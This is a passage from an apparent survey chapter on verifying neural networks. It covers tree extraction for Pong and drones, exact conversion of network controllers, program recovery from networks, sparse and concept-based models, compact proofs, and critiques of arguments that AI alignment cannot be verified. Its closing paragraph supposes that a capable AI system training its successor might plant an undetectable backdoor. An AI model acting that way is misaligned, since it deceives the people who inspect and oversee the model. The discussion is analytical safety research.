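In Atari Pong, the network reads the screen, while the tree reads seven numbers, such as the ball's position and velocity. For comparison, Bastani and colleagues ran Reluplex on another network that reads the same seven numbers. Reluplex took between 12 seconds and 11 minutes on four of the five states and had not finished the fifth after an hour. Network verifiers have improved greatly since then, so the difference is probably smaller today. Robustness is also weak evidence that the tree plays well. Bastani and colleagues could not prove that the tree never loses, because they had no mathematical description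 of the Atari game.

Bastani and colleagues therefore wrote a toy version in which a wall replaces the opponent, trained a network of 600 units on it, and extracted a tree with 31 nodes. Like the proof about the adding program two sections ago, the proof uses an invariant, which is that a ball starting in the upper half of the screen is back there within 40 steps. Applying this repeatedly shows that the ball never gets past the paddle. The ball's motion and the tree's decisions are both piecewise linear, so a solver can check all starting states at once, provided the ball's vertical speed is at least one unit per step.

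The first attempt at this proof failed. The tree had played 50 perfect test games, but the solver found a starting position near the edge of the screen from which the paddle moves back and forth and can miss the ball. Bastani and colleagues found the faulty decision in the tree and added one test at the top to override it. The solver then proved that the repaired tree never loses. Making the paddle slightly longer also fixed the problem.

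The cart-pole proof is weaker because it covers only ten steps of a 200-step run, starts from a narrow range of states, and replaces the physics with a linear approximation. Bastani and colleagues also wanted to prove stability, meaning that the pole returns to upright. Neither the network nor the tree copied from it was stable, because the score only measured whether the pole fell. The researchers obtained a stable tree by copying a classical controller instead of a network.

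### A proof about the copy does not cover the network

The original toy Pong network succeeded from the starting position where the tree failed. The network may have faults that the tree lacks, but Bastani and colleagues point out that they have no way of knowing. A proof about the tree applies to the network only if both choose the same action in every state relevant to the proof.

Proving that an extracted tree is equivalent to the network is as hard as verifying the network. The simplest possible tree is a single leaf that always chooses "stay". A network is equivalent to it if and only if the network never chooses anything else. Checking this is a safety question, so it is coNP-complete for ReLU networks. For a larger tree, a verifier has to check, for each leaf, that the network chooses the leaf's action throughout the box of inputs that leads to that leaf. The Atari Pong tree has 385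 leaves, so this would mean solving 385 network verification problems, which extracting the tree was meant to avoid. The tree and the network would usually differ, because a tree that tests one feature at a time can only approximate a slanted boundary between two actions.

Comparing two networks is no easier. Teuber, Kleine Büning and colleagues (2021), in *Geometric Path Enumeration for Equivalence Verification of Neural Networks*, prove that it is coNP-complete to decide whether the outputs of two ReLU networks always stay within ε of each other. Stargalla and colleagues prove the same for exact equality if both networks have two hidden layers. It is therefore also hard to verify that a smaller network matches the large network it replaces.

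Farooq and Iqbal (2026), in *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation*, tried using a high rate of agreement in place of equivalence. They studied teams of simulated drones that exchange messages while searching a 20 × 20 grid for three targets, and copied each drone's network into a tree with about 1,800 tests. With only the drone's raw observations as features, the trees agreed with the networks on 78.2% of recorded states. With hand-designed features, such as the distance to the nearest target, agreement rose to 97.9%. A model checker, a program that explores all the states a system can reach, then calculated a 0.3% probability of a collision among five drones, below the limit of 1%. The check took 52 minutes for five drones and almost four hours for seven.

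Farooq and Iqbal also derive a bound for the networks. If tree and network disagree with probability $\varepsilon$ at each of $H$ steps, then

$$p_{\text{network}} \le p_{\text{tree}} + H\varepsilon.$$

With 200 steps and 2.1% disagreement, the right-hand side is about 4.2, which is uninformative because a probability can't exceed 1. To keep the right-hand side below 1%, the tree would have to agree with the network more than 99.996% of the time. Farooq and Iqbal instead ran 10,000 simulations of the networks and found collisions in 0.2% of them. That is reassuring, but they could have got the same estimate without extracting a tree.

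Even the result about the trees is not a strict guarantee, because the model checker relies on estimates of how neighbouring drones behave. For seven drones, Farooq and Iqbal calculate that errors in these estimates could add 1.68 percentage points in the worst case. That is more than the 1% limit, although they write that the total would still be well below it.

### Exact conversion of small controllers

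A program can convert the network into a tree that computes exactly the same function, which leaves no gap between the two. *Exact and Cost-Effective Automated Transformation of Neural Network Controllers to Decision Tree* (Chang, Dahlin and colleagues, 2023) gives a method for ReLU networks that choose the action with the largest output. Each test in the tree checks whether a weighted sum of the inputs is positive, so the tree can divide the input space along slanted boundaries.

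One of their examples has a single hidden unit, $\max(0, x_1)$, and three outputs: 0.001, 0 and the value of that unit. The resulting tree has three leaves. Its first test is whether the unit is active. If the unit is inactive, the first output is the largest, so the network chooses action 1. If it is active, the third output equals $x_1$, so a second test compares $x_1$ with 0.001. The tree then chooses action 3 if $x_1$ is larger and action 1 otherwise.

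For larger networks, the algorithm goes through the units layer by layer. At each unit, it solves a linear program to check whether the earlier tests leave both states possible, and the tree branches only if they do. Once every unit's state is fixed, further tests compare the outputs.

The tree is essentially a list of the network's linear regions, so it stays small when the network has few inputs and few layers. A network with two hidden layers of 32 units has at most about 280,000 regions if it has two inputs, and about 1.7 billion if it has four.

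Chang and colleagues converted neural network controllers into decision trees for two tasks: cart-pole, which has four inputs, and mountain car, which has two inputs and involves rocking a car with a weak engine out of a valley. Every conversion took less than a minute. Verifying the tree was up to 21 times faster than verifying the network for mountain car, and up to twice as fast for cart-pole, because the tree doesn't need the variables for hidden units that the network needs at every time step. The proof about the tree also holds for the network, apart from rounding errors, so the developer can keep running the network.

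Verification is still hard over many time steps. For the network with one hidden unit, a solver that handled all the steps at once needed more than 60,000 seconds beyond 38 steps. With the equivalent three-leaf tree, the solver reached 64 steps. For cart-pole, it got no further than ten steps with either the network or the tree. To cover longer runs, Chang and colleagues computed a box around all reachable states after every step or two. This method is sound, but the boxes can become too loose to show whether the property holds.

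### How large the verified trees are

Atari Pong is the largest of these tasks on which a verified copy matched its network's score, but the proof covers robustness at only five states. The drone trees are bigger, but in the verified model the drone team finds all three targets in 43.8% of runs, compared with 48.2% for the networks. The largest tree with a proof covering a whole task for unlimited time has about 30 nodes and plays toy Pong.

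Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani study ensembles because they expect that single trees may not be sufficient for non-trivial problems. All the trees above also take a short list of meaningful numbers as input, and the proofs don't cover any model that extracts such numbers from a camera image.

A tree that a program can verify may still be too large for a person to read. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that anyone can trace the rules behind one decision of a VIPER tree, but people can't work through a deep tree themselves. Farooq and Iqbal suggest that auditors read only the 8 to 15 nodes that lead to likely collisions. *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning* (2026) describes a method that cuts branches from copied trees step by step, so that a person can see how each cut affects the decisions and the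 score.

### Recovering programs from networks

A tree has no loops, so it can't express a method that works for inputs of any length, such as adding two numbers digit by digit. In *Opening the AI black box*, Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024) extracted Python programs with loops from small recurrent networks, which read a sequence one item at a time and update a hidden state.

The MIPS method looks for whole numbers or bits in the hidden state. If a hidden value is always 1.7, 3.2, 6.2 or 7.7, for example, the gaps between these values are multiples of 1.5, so the network is probably storing the whole numbers 1, 2, 4 and 5. In a network that adds binary numbers, the hidden states form four clusters, which correspond to two bits: the current digit of the answer and the carry. MIPS then tabulates how each input item changes these values and searches for the shortest formula that fits the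 table.

MIPS solved 32 of 62 simple tasks, including 13 that GPT-4 Turbo, then OpenAI's newest model, could not solve by writing code from examples. That comparison is now out of date. Michaud and colleagues kept only tasks that a network had learned perfectly, and they counted a task as solved if the program passed every test, which does not prove that it is always correct.

In *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) translate small transformers into RASP, a family of programming languages whose operations mirror those of a transformer. An exact translation exists if a simplifying assumption about one type of layer holds, but its length grows exponentially with the size of the transformer. The translation of a four-layer model that finds the most frequent character in a string has 16,201,616 lines. Huang and colleagues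 then remove every part that has little effect on the output, which leaves three lines that count how often each character occurs and pick the character with the highest count.

An extraction counts as successful if the program gives the same answers as the transformer on at least 90% of sampled inputs. The transformers handled longer inputs than those they were trained on for eight algorithmic tasks and 14 formal languages. Extraction succeeded for all eight of these tasks and nine of these languages. It failed for all six tasks and languages on which the transformers did not handle longer inputs. Huang and colleagues think it unlikely that a whole language model can be turned into a simple program of this kind, though parts of one might be.

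A 90% match is far too low for us to infer much about the transformer from a proof about the program. Someone who deploys the program instead of the transformer doesn't need the two to match, and could try to verify the program directly. Huang and colleagues show that a restricted form of their language is equivalent to C-RASP, the counting language that Jiang and colleagues built a verifier for.

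### Policies written as programs

Developers can also search for a readable policy from the start. *Scheduling That Speaks* (2026) gives an example from factory scheduling. One rule prioritises the job with the most work remaining if a weighted sum of five measurements is high enough. The number of available operations has a weight of +1.20 and the variability of their durations has a weight of −1.84, so a reader can see that the rule applies mainly when many operations are available and their durations are similar.

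Older methods of this kind needed a specially designed programming language for each type of task, which limited what the policies could express. Language models remove this restriction because they can write policies in ordinary code, but they tend to produce poor values for a controller's constants. *Combining Large Language Models and Gradient-Free Optimization for Automatic Control Policy Synthesis* (2025) therefore uses a language model to write the program's structure and a numerical optimiser to tune the constants.

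In *PolicyEvolve* (2025), a language model writes Python policies for multi-player games and revises them until they win more than 60% of their games against earlier policies. Because the program itself plays the game, rather than copying a network that does, a proof about the program applies directly to the policy in use. Developers can also use the proof tools for ordinary software. But a high win rate in tests doesn't prove that a policy is free of faults, since the toy Pong tree had a perfect win rate before the solver found its fault.

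## The case for and against betting on interpretable models

Copying a network into a small tree or program has worked only for small tasks so far. Three larger proposals still rely on readable models. One is to use only readable models for important decisions, another is to turn what networks learn into code with proofs, and a third is to train large networks whose parts people can read.

### Readable models for high-stakes decisions

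The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that courts, hospitals and banks should stop explaining opaque models after the fact and use models that people can read instead. An explanation of an opaque model must be wrong somewhere, Rudin reasons, because an explanation that always agreed with the model could replace it. Rudin also disputes that readable models are less accurate, at least on data with meaningful features. One of Rudin's examples predicts whether someone will be arrested within two years, about as accurately as a commercial product that may use more than 130 factors:

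- If the person is male and aged 18–20, predict an arrest.
- Otherwise, if the person is 21–23 and has two or three earlier offences, predict an arrest.
- Otherwise, if the person has more than three earlier offences, predict an arrest.
- Otherwise, predict no arrest.

Anyone can check that this model violates the fairness property from the first section. It predicts an arrest for a 19-year-old man with no record but not for a 19-year-old woman with no record.

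The list is easy to check because it is short. A long chain of rules with three conditions each can encode a 3-SAT formula, just as a decision set can. But ten such rules mention at most 30 features, and if these are yes/no features, a program can try all of their roughly one billion combinations. Rudin's proposal therefore helps verification mainly by limiting the size of models. *The Standard Interpretable Model* (Barbiero, De Felice and colleagues, 2026) describes Rudin's approach as training for accuracy under the constraint that a particular user can understand the result, which usually keeps models small.

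They also point out that trees and linear models rest on the assumption that their inputs are meaningful. Ages and earlier offences are meaningful but pixels are not, and readable models lose the most accuracy on photographs.

### Turning learned behaviour into proved code

In 2023, the physicist Max Tegmark and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro proposed using neural networks only for learning. An AI system would extract what a network has learned, write it as ordinary code, and prove that the code meets a specification. People would then run the code instead of the network, on hardware that runs only programs with such a proof.

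In 2024, David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues made a related proposal called guaranteed safe AI, which has three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings, a specification states which effects are acceptable, and a verifier proves that the system meets the specification in the world model. The proposal does not require the system itself to be readable.

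Rice's theorem doesn't rule out either proposal, because the hardware can reject safe programs that lack a proof. The compilation argument poses a more serious problem. Unless the polynomial hierarchy collapses, no class of models is both easy to check and compact enough to replace every network. Tegmark and Omohundro are in effect betting that the networks people care about have learned something with a compact description.

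As of late 2026, progress on the steps is very uneven. AI systems can now prove many programs correct, including a small operating system. Extraction is far behind. A method by Michaud, Tegmark and colleagues recovered programs for only some simple tasks. Language models can now avoid extraction by writing both the code and the proof themselves. This works for tasks that a programmer could specify and solve, such as writing a file system, but it doesn't produce a compact program for recognising dogs.

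### Sparse networks

The third bet is to keep the large network but change how developers train it. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained transformers at OpenAI on Python code. They forced most of the weights to be zero by keeping only the largest ones in each matrix after every training step. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero.

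They then tested the models on 20 simple tasks, such as choosing whether to end a string with a single or double quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest part of the network, or circuit, that still performs the task when every other unit is frozen at its average value. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predict code equally well.

The circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes and 9 connections. One unit detects an opening quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A later attention head finds the opening mark and copies its type to the end of the string.

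A second circuit decides whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. It averages an "open bracket" signal over all the preceding text and checks whether the average is high enough. By reading this circuit, Gao and colleagues found inputs that make the full model fail. They realised that a very long list would dilute the average, and the model did fail on long nested lists. Ordinary models of similar ability failed in the same way.

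Safety questions remain hard for sparse networks, because ReLU networks are NP-hard to verify even if each unit has only two inputs. Readable weights do not remove this difficulty. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) finds that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in sparse transformers can be explained individually, far more than in ordinary transformers. But every weight in the 3-SAT network also has a simple explanation, such as "this connects $x$ to the fourth clause", and such networks are still NP-hard to verify.

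Sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of the same ability, and Gao and colleagues had trouble keeping them interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They consider it infeasible to train frontier models this way. They suggest building readable models up to the level of GPT-3, released in 2020, or training a sparse model to imitate a frontier model on one important kind of behaviour, such as deception. A proof about the imitation would not cover the original, just as a proof about a VIPER tree does not cover the network it copies.

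### Networks with labelled concepts

Concept-based models are designed to make a network's intermediate results meaningful. The network computes a score for each of many named concepts, and a simple final layer then turns these scores into the output. Barbiero and colleagues call Steerling-8B the largest such language model available. It has about 33,000 concepts with labels and 101,000 without. Among the labelled concepts, its predictions depend almost entirely on about 500, which is still too many for a person to follow.

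Accurate labels do not make a model easy to verify either. For example, a model could have one concept for each clause of a 3-SAT formula, labelled "clause 1 holds", "clause 2 holds" and so on, and a linear final layer that adds up the concepts and outputs yes if all of them are present. Every label is accurate, but finding out whether the model ever outputs yes means solving 3-SAT, because it requires determining whether all the concepts can occur together.

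The concepts do provide a useful relaxation, because a program can quickly compute the worst output of a linear final layer over all combinations of concept scores, including those no input can produce. If even that output is acceptable, the model is safe. But as with tree ensembles, the bound is too loose to show that the eight-clause formula is unsatisfiable.

The shortcut requires all information to pass through the concepts, which makes language models much worse. Barbiero and colleagues trained small models on simple children's stories, with 623 concepts and a vocabulary of 2,000 tokens. A perplexity of 20 means that a model predicts as well as if it were guessing among 20 equally likely tokens. The pure concept model had more than ten times the perplexity of an ordinary model.

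Their remedy is a residual, a second path that carries whatever the concepts miss. They train it so that it cannot influence how the concept path learns, and so that changing a concept should have the same effect with or without it. According to the abstract, the resulting models match equivalent opaque ones, but in the experiment the residual closes only most of the gap between the two. With the residual switched off, perplexity returns to roughly the level of the pure concept model.

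Bounding the concept path alone does not bound the complete output, because the residual could change it. A verifier must therefore also bound the residual, which comes from an ordinary neural network. In this experiment, the developer could not get most of the accuracy while keeping the easily checked final layer.

Labels can also be wrong. Developers often get them from models that process both images and text, so Barbiero and colleagues tested three of these models on images with increasing amounts of red. The three mostly gave different answers about which of two images was redder, and two could change their answer when the images swapped places. If the label "dangerous" is unreliable, a proof that a model never acts when that concept is present is worth little.

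### Short proofs from understanding

A readable network may still belong to a class that is hard to verify, but understanding one particular network can suggest a short proof about it. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, tested this on 151 small transformers. Each takes four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and should output the largest. On average, the models are right on 99.92% of the $64^4$ (about 16.8 million) possible inputs.

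The researchers first worked out that the transformer attends more to larger numbers and copies what it attends to. Raising a number by 1 multiplies its attention relative to the others by about 3.4, so for the input 39, 39, 39, 40, the 40 gets about 3.4/(3.4 + 3) of the attention, or 53%.

They then wrote 102 programs that compute a guaranteed lower bound on accuracy, each using a different amount of this explanation.

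| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run the model on every input | 141 trillion | 99.92% |
| Use the division of the model into separate paths | 34 million | 95.31% |
| Use the whole explanation | 2 million | 70.2% |
| Use the whole explanation, but combine bounds naively | 2 million | 34.9% |

The second proof checks the model only on sequences with at most three different numbers. If the model is right on all the related sequences of this kind, a mathematical property of attention guarantees that it is right on the full sequence. The proof therefore needs about four million times less computation than brute force.

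The proofs that need less computation avoid handling three numbers at once, so they can underestimate the minimum output. Suppose the output is the sum of $y$ and $-y + z$, where $y$ runs from 0 to 63 and $z$ is 0 or 1. The true minimum is 0, but minimising the two parts separately gives −63, because their minimums occur at different values of $y$. Gross and colleagues move the average effect of $y$ from the second part to the first. The parts become ½ and $z - ½$, whose separate minimums add up to 0. In the last two rows of the table, this step doubles the certified accuracy.

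These proofs establish average accuracy but don't rule out errors. A certificate of 95.31% means the model could be wrong on almost 790,000 inputs, although it is actually wrong on about 13,000. Such a proof is useful if the aim is a low error rate on random inputs, but not if an adversary chooses the input.

The main obstacle to proving things about larger models is what Gross and colleagues call structureless noise. The explanation describes each weight matrix only approximately. The leftover errors mostly cancel when the model multiplies the matrices, but a proof has to assume the worst case unless someone can explain the cancellation. When the researchers approximated each matrix separately, the guaranteed accuracy fell to almost nothing. They suspect there is often no short explanation for the cancellation. If so, a deep network could be largely understood and still have no short proof.

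Follow-up work has extended the method to other small models. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) found a better explanation of networks that combine symmetries, which gave shorter proofs of tighter bounds. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) studies the fully connected layers that the first experiment left out, aiming for a proof whose length grows with the number of weights plus the number of inputs, instead of with their product. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) outlines how crosscoders, a tool for finding features across the layers of a model, could "in principle" yield a compact proof. For now the method is more useful for grading explanations than for certifying models. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes it as a test of how accurate and simple any proposed explanation is.

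### The difficulty of finding circuits

Someone has to find the explanation before it can shorten a proof. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) analysed many versions of this problem and found that many are intractable, even if an approximate answer is enough. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), which is about finding circuits with provable guarantees, cites their study.

Checking whether a proposed circuit is faithful to a network on every input is coNP-hard. To see why, suppose a network adds the outputs of a readable part and a second part built from a 3-SAT formula, and the second part outputs 0 on every input exactly when the formula is unsatisfiable. The readable part is then a faithful circuit for the whole network if and only if the formula is unsatisfiable.

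Finding the smallest circuit can be hard even for a single input. Suppose every first-layer unit outputs 1 on that input. Each second-layer unit has a list of first-layer units and computes 1 minus the sum of their outputs, or 0 if that is negative, so it outputs 1 only if every unit on its list has been deleted. The network outputs yes if all the second-layer units output 0. Deleting as many first-layer units as possible without changing this output means keeping the smallest set that contains a unit from every list. Finding that set is the same NP-complete problem that makes smallest sufficient reasons hard to find for decision trees.

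Gao and colleagues avoid these problems by not seeking guarantees. Their program uses gradient descent to learn which units to delete and tests the remaining circuit on examples. It often leaves unnecessary units in, and the researchers spent about a day on each circuit they analysed, partly to remove these units by hand. Sparse training makes this search more likely to succeed, but it doesn't guarantee that the circuit is the smallest possible or correct on untested inputs.

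### Is the specification the weaker link?

Andrew Dickson argued in 2024 that advocates of provably safe AI worry about the wrong part of the problem. Proofs are about symbols, and nobody has anything close to a complete set of symbolic rules for physics, chemistry or biology. A proof that a new molecule is harmless, for example, would depend on a model of the human body that doesn't exist.

Omohundro answered that the basic laws of physics are known for all ordinary purposes. Engineering disciplines have formal models of materials, fluids and circuits, with rules for safe design, and some groups are already writing such models in the proof language Lean. Omohundro also described a narrower goal than the one Dickson was attacking: protecting infrastructure through software without security holes, hardware that doesn't leak secrets, and controls on the computers that run AI. This goal does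 not include proving that something like a human brain will always act safely.

The first part of this answer is weak. Nobody can compute how a drug acts from the laws of particle physics, so engineers use approximations that are fitted to measurements and hold only under limited conditions. A proof based on these approximations has the same limits, as the cart-pole proof did.

The narrower goal is more convincing because its specifications concern the system itself. Unlike "this program harms nobody", "this chip never outputs its key" is a precise statement about the system. A program might send a remote database a series of ordinary requests that trigger an unknown bug. To rule that out, the specification would have to describe every system the program could reach.

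Events since 2024 support both sides. Omohundro cited experts who expected AI to prove theorems as well as a human PhD by 2026, and AI has passed that level. But most failures in recent verification projects are the kind we would expect from Dickson's argument. Better provers do not fix errors such as the wrong encryption formula, which no specification covered.

### Do general systems rule out proofs?

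A broader objection is that the theorems make it impossible to prove that a general AI is safe. *The Alignment Trap* (Yao, 2025) argues that as AI becomes more capable, society will demand error rates close to zero just as checking them becomes intractable.

The hardness proof takes a logical formula with $m$ variables and builds a system that misbehaves on exactly the assignments that make the formula false. A single such assignment gives an error rate of $2^{-m}$, so deciding whether the error rate is below any threshold smaller than that is coNP-complete. The proof concerns systems built to encode formulas, but the same kind of system can also express "always do the safe thing", which is trivial to prove safe.

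Yao then claims that a realistic requirement, such as an error rate below $10^{-9}$, is intractable for any sufficiently complex system. The theorem doesn't imply this, because its threshold falls as systems become more complex. With 30 variables the threshold is about $10^{-9}$, but a computer can test all billion cases. With 100 variables it is about $10^{-30}$, so the requirement is far outside the range the proof covers. Three billion random tests without a failure would show with 95% confidence that the system meets the requirement. That evidence would not hold against an adversary, or if the inputs in use differ from those in the tests.

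Yao's other theorems have more basic problems:

- One says that only a fraction $2^{-2^m}$ of systems are safe, because it assumes that exactly one function is safe. If safety fixes the output on only ten inputs, one function in 1,024 is safe. The rarity of a function also says little about whether training can find it, since programs that sort lists correctly are just as rare among all possible functions.
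- Another says that the weights of robustly safe ReLU networks have zero volume. Its proof treats the safety margin as a continuous function of the weights. But then any network with some margin to spare stays safe under all small enough changes to its weights, so the safe set has positive volume. In Yao's own experiment, 0.372% of 50,000 random linear systems met the safety threshold.
- A third says that for any list of alignment techniques, some system defeats them all. The technique "replace the system with one that always does the safe thing" is a counterexample. It is useless, but the theorem doesn't require techniques to preserve usefulness.

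*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) makes a more careful argument. It assumes that a general AI can run any program and rewrite itself without restriction. It then applies Rice's theorem to the rewriting to prove that no algorithm can always tell whether a system's next change will alter its safety status. The paper accepts that people can certify one fixed, finite system, but concludes that lasting certification is possible only for systems that have stopped changing what they compute.

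This conclusion doesn't follow from the theorem. Suppose each self-modification adds 1 to every answer a program gives, and a program is safe if it always answers and never answers 13. No algorithm can decide for every program whether the next version will be safe. But if a program answers 14 to everything, its answer will rise by 1 with each modification, and one line of algebra proves that it stays safe forever. This example satisfies all the conditions of the theorem. The theorem rules out a method that works for every program, but it doesn't rule out a proof about this one.

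Gumbau Mezquita also argues that adding AI supervisors only moves the problem, because a supervisor must be as general as the system it checks. That may be true of a supervisor that has to predict behaviour unaided. But a proof checker doesn't have to do that, because the system under supervision supplies the proof. A small checker that never changes can check the work of a much more capable prover.

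Another of the paper's theorems identifies a real limit of testing. For any finite set of inputs, some system behaves well on those inputs and badly elsewhere, so a verifier that sees only the system's answers on them can miss the bad behaviour. The paper extends this limit to every verifier that finishes in finite time, but a verifier can also read the program, for example to prove a property with a loop invariant.

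### Designers choose the model, but so does training

The defenders' best reply to all such theorems is that they concern the worst member of a class, and designers can choose to build a better one. Omohundro makes this point about the halting problem, arguing that nobody has to verify arbitrary software if engineers design their software for verification.

Yao answers that the worst case will occur in practice, because capable systems are optimisers that search for edge cases. But Yao confuses the worst input with the worst model. A proof already covers the worst input, however cleverly someone searches for it. The hardness theorems are about the worst model, and searching for bad inputs doesn't change which model the designer has built.

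The reply is strongest for ordinary software, where people or AI agents write every line and can structure the program to make it easier to prove correct. For a neural network, the designer chooses the architecture, data and objective, and training sets the weights. Ordinary training doesn't favour weights that are easy to verify, just as it doesn't produce large-spread forests. Designers can add verifiability to the objective, but this has greatly reduced accuracy on image tasks.

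Developers can also train many models and deploy the first one for which they find a proof. This works if a reasonable share of trained models have short proofs, which nobody has shown for large networks. It also favours any model that passes because of a bug in the verifier, so developers who use this method need proofs that a second program can check.

Under standard cryptographic assumptions, a dishonest developer can plant a backdoor that no efficient method can detect, and a capable AI system that helps to train its successor might do the same. The worst-case theorems then matter again for anyone inspecting the model. They matter less if no model may run without a proof that it meets its specification, because a correct checker will never accept a proof of a false statement. The dishonest party would have to exploit something the specification leaves out.
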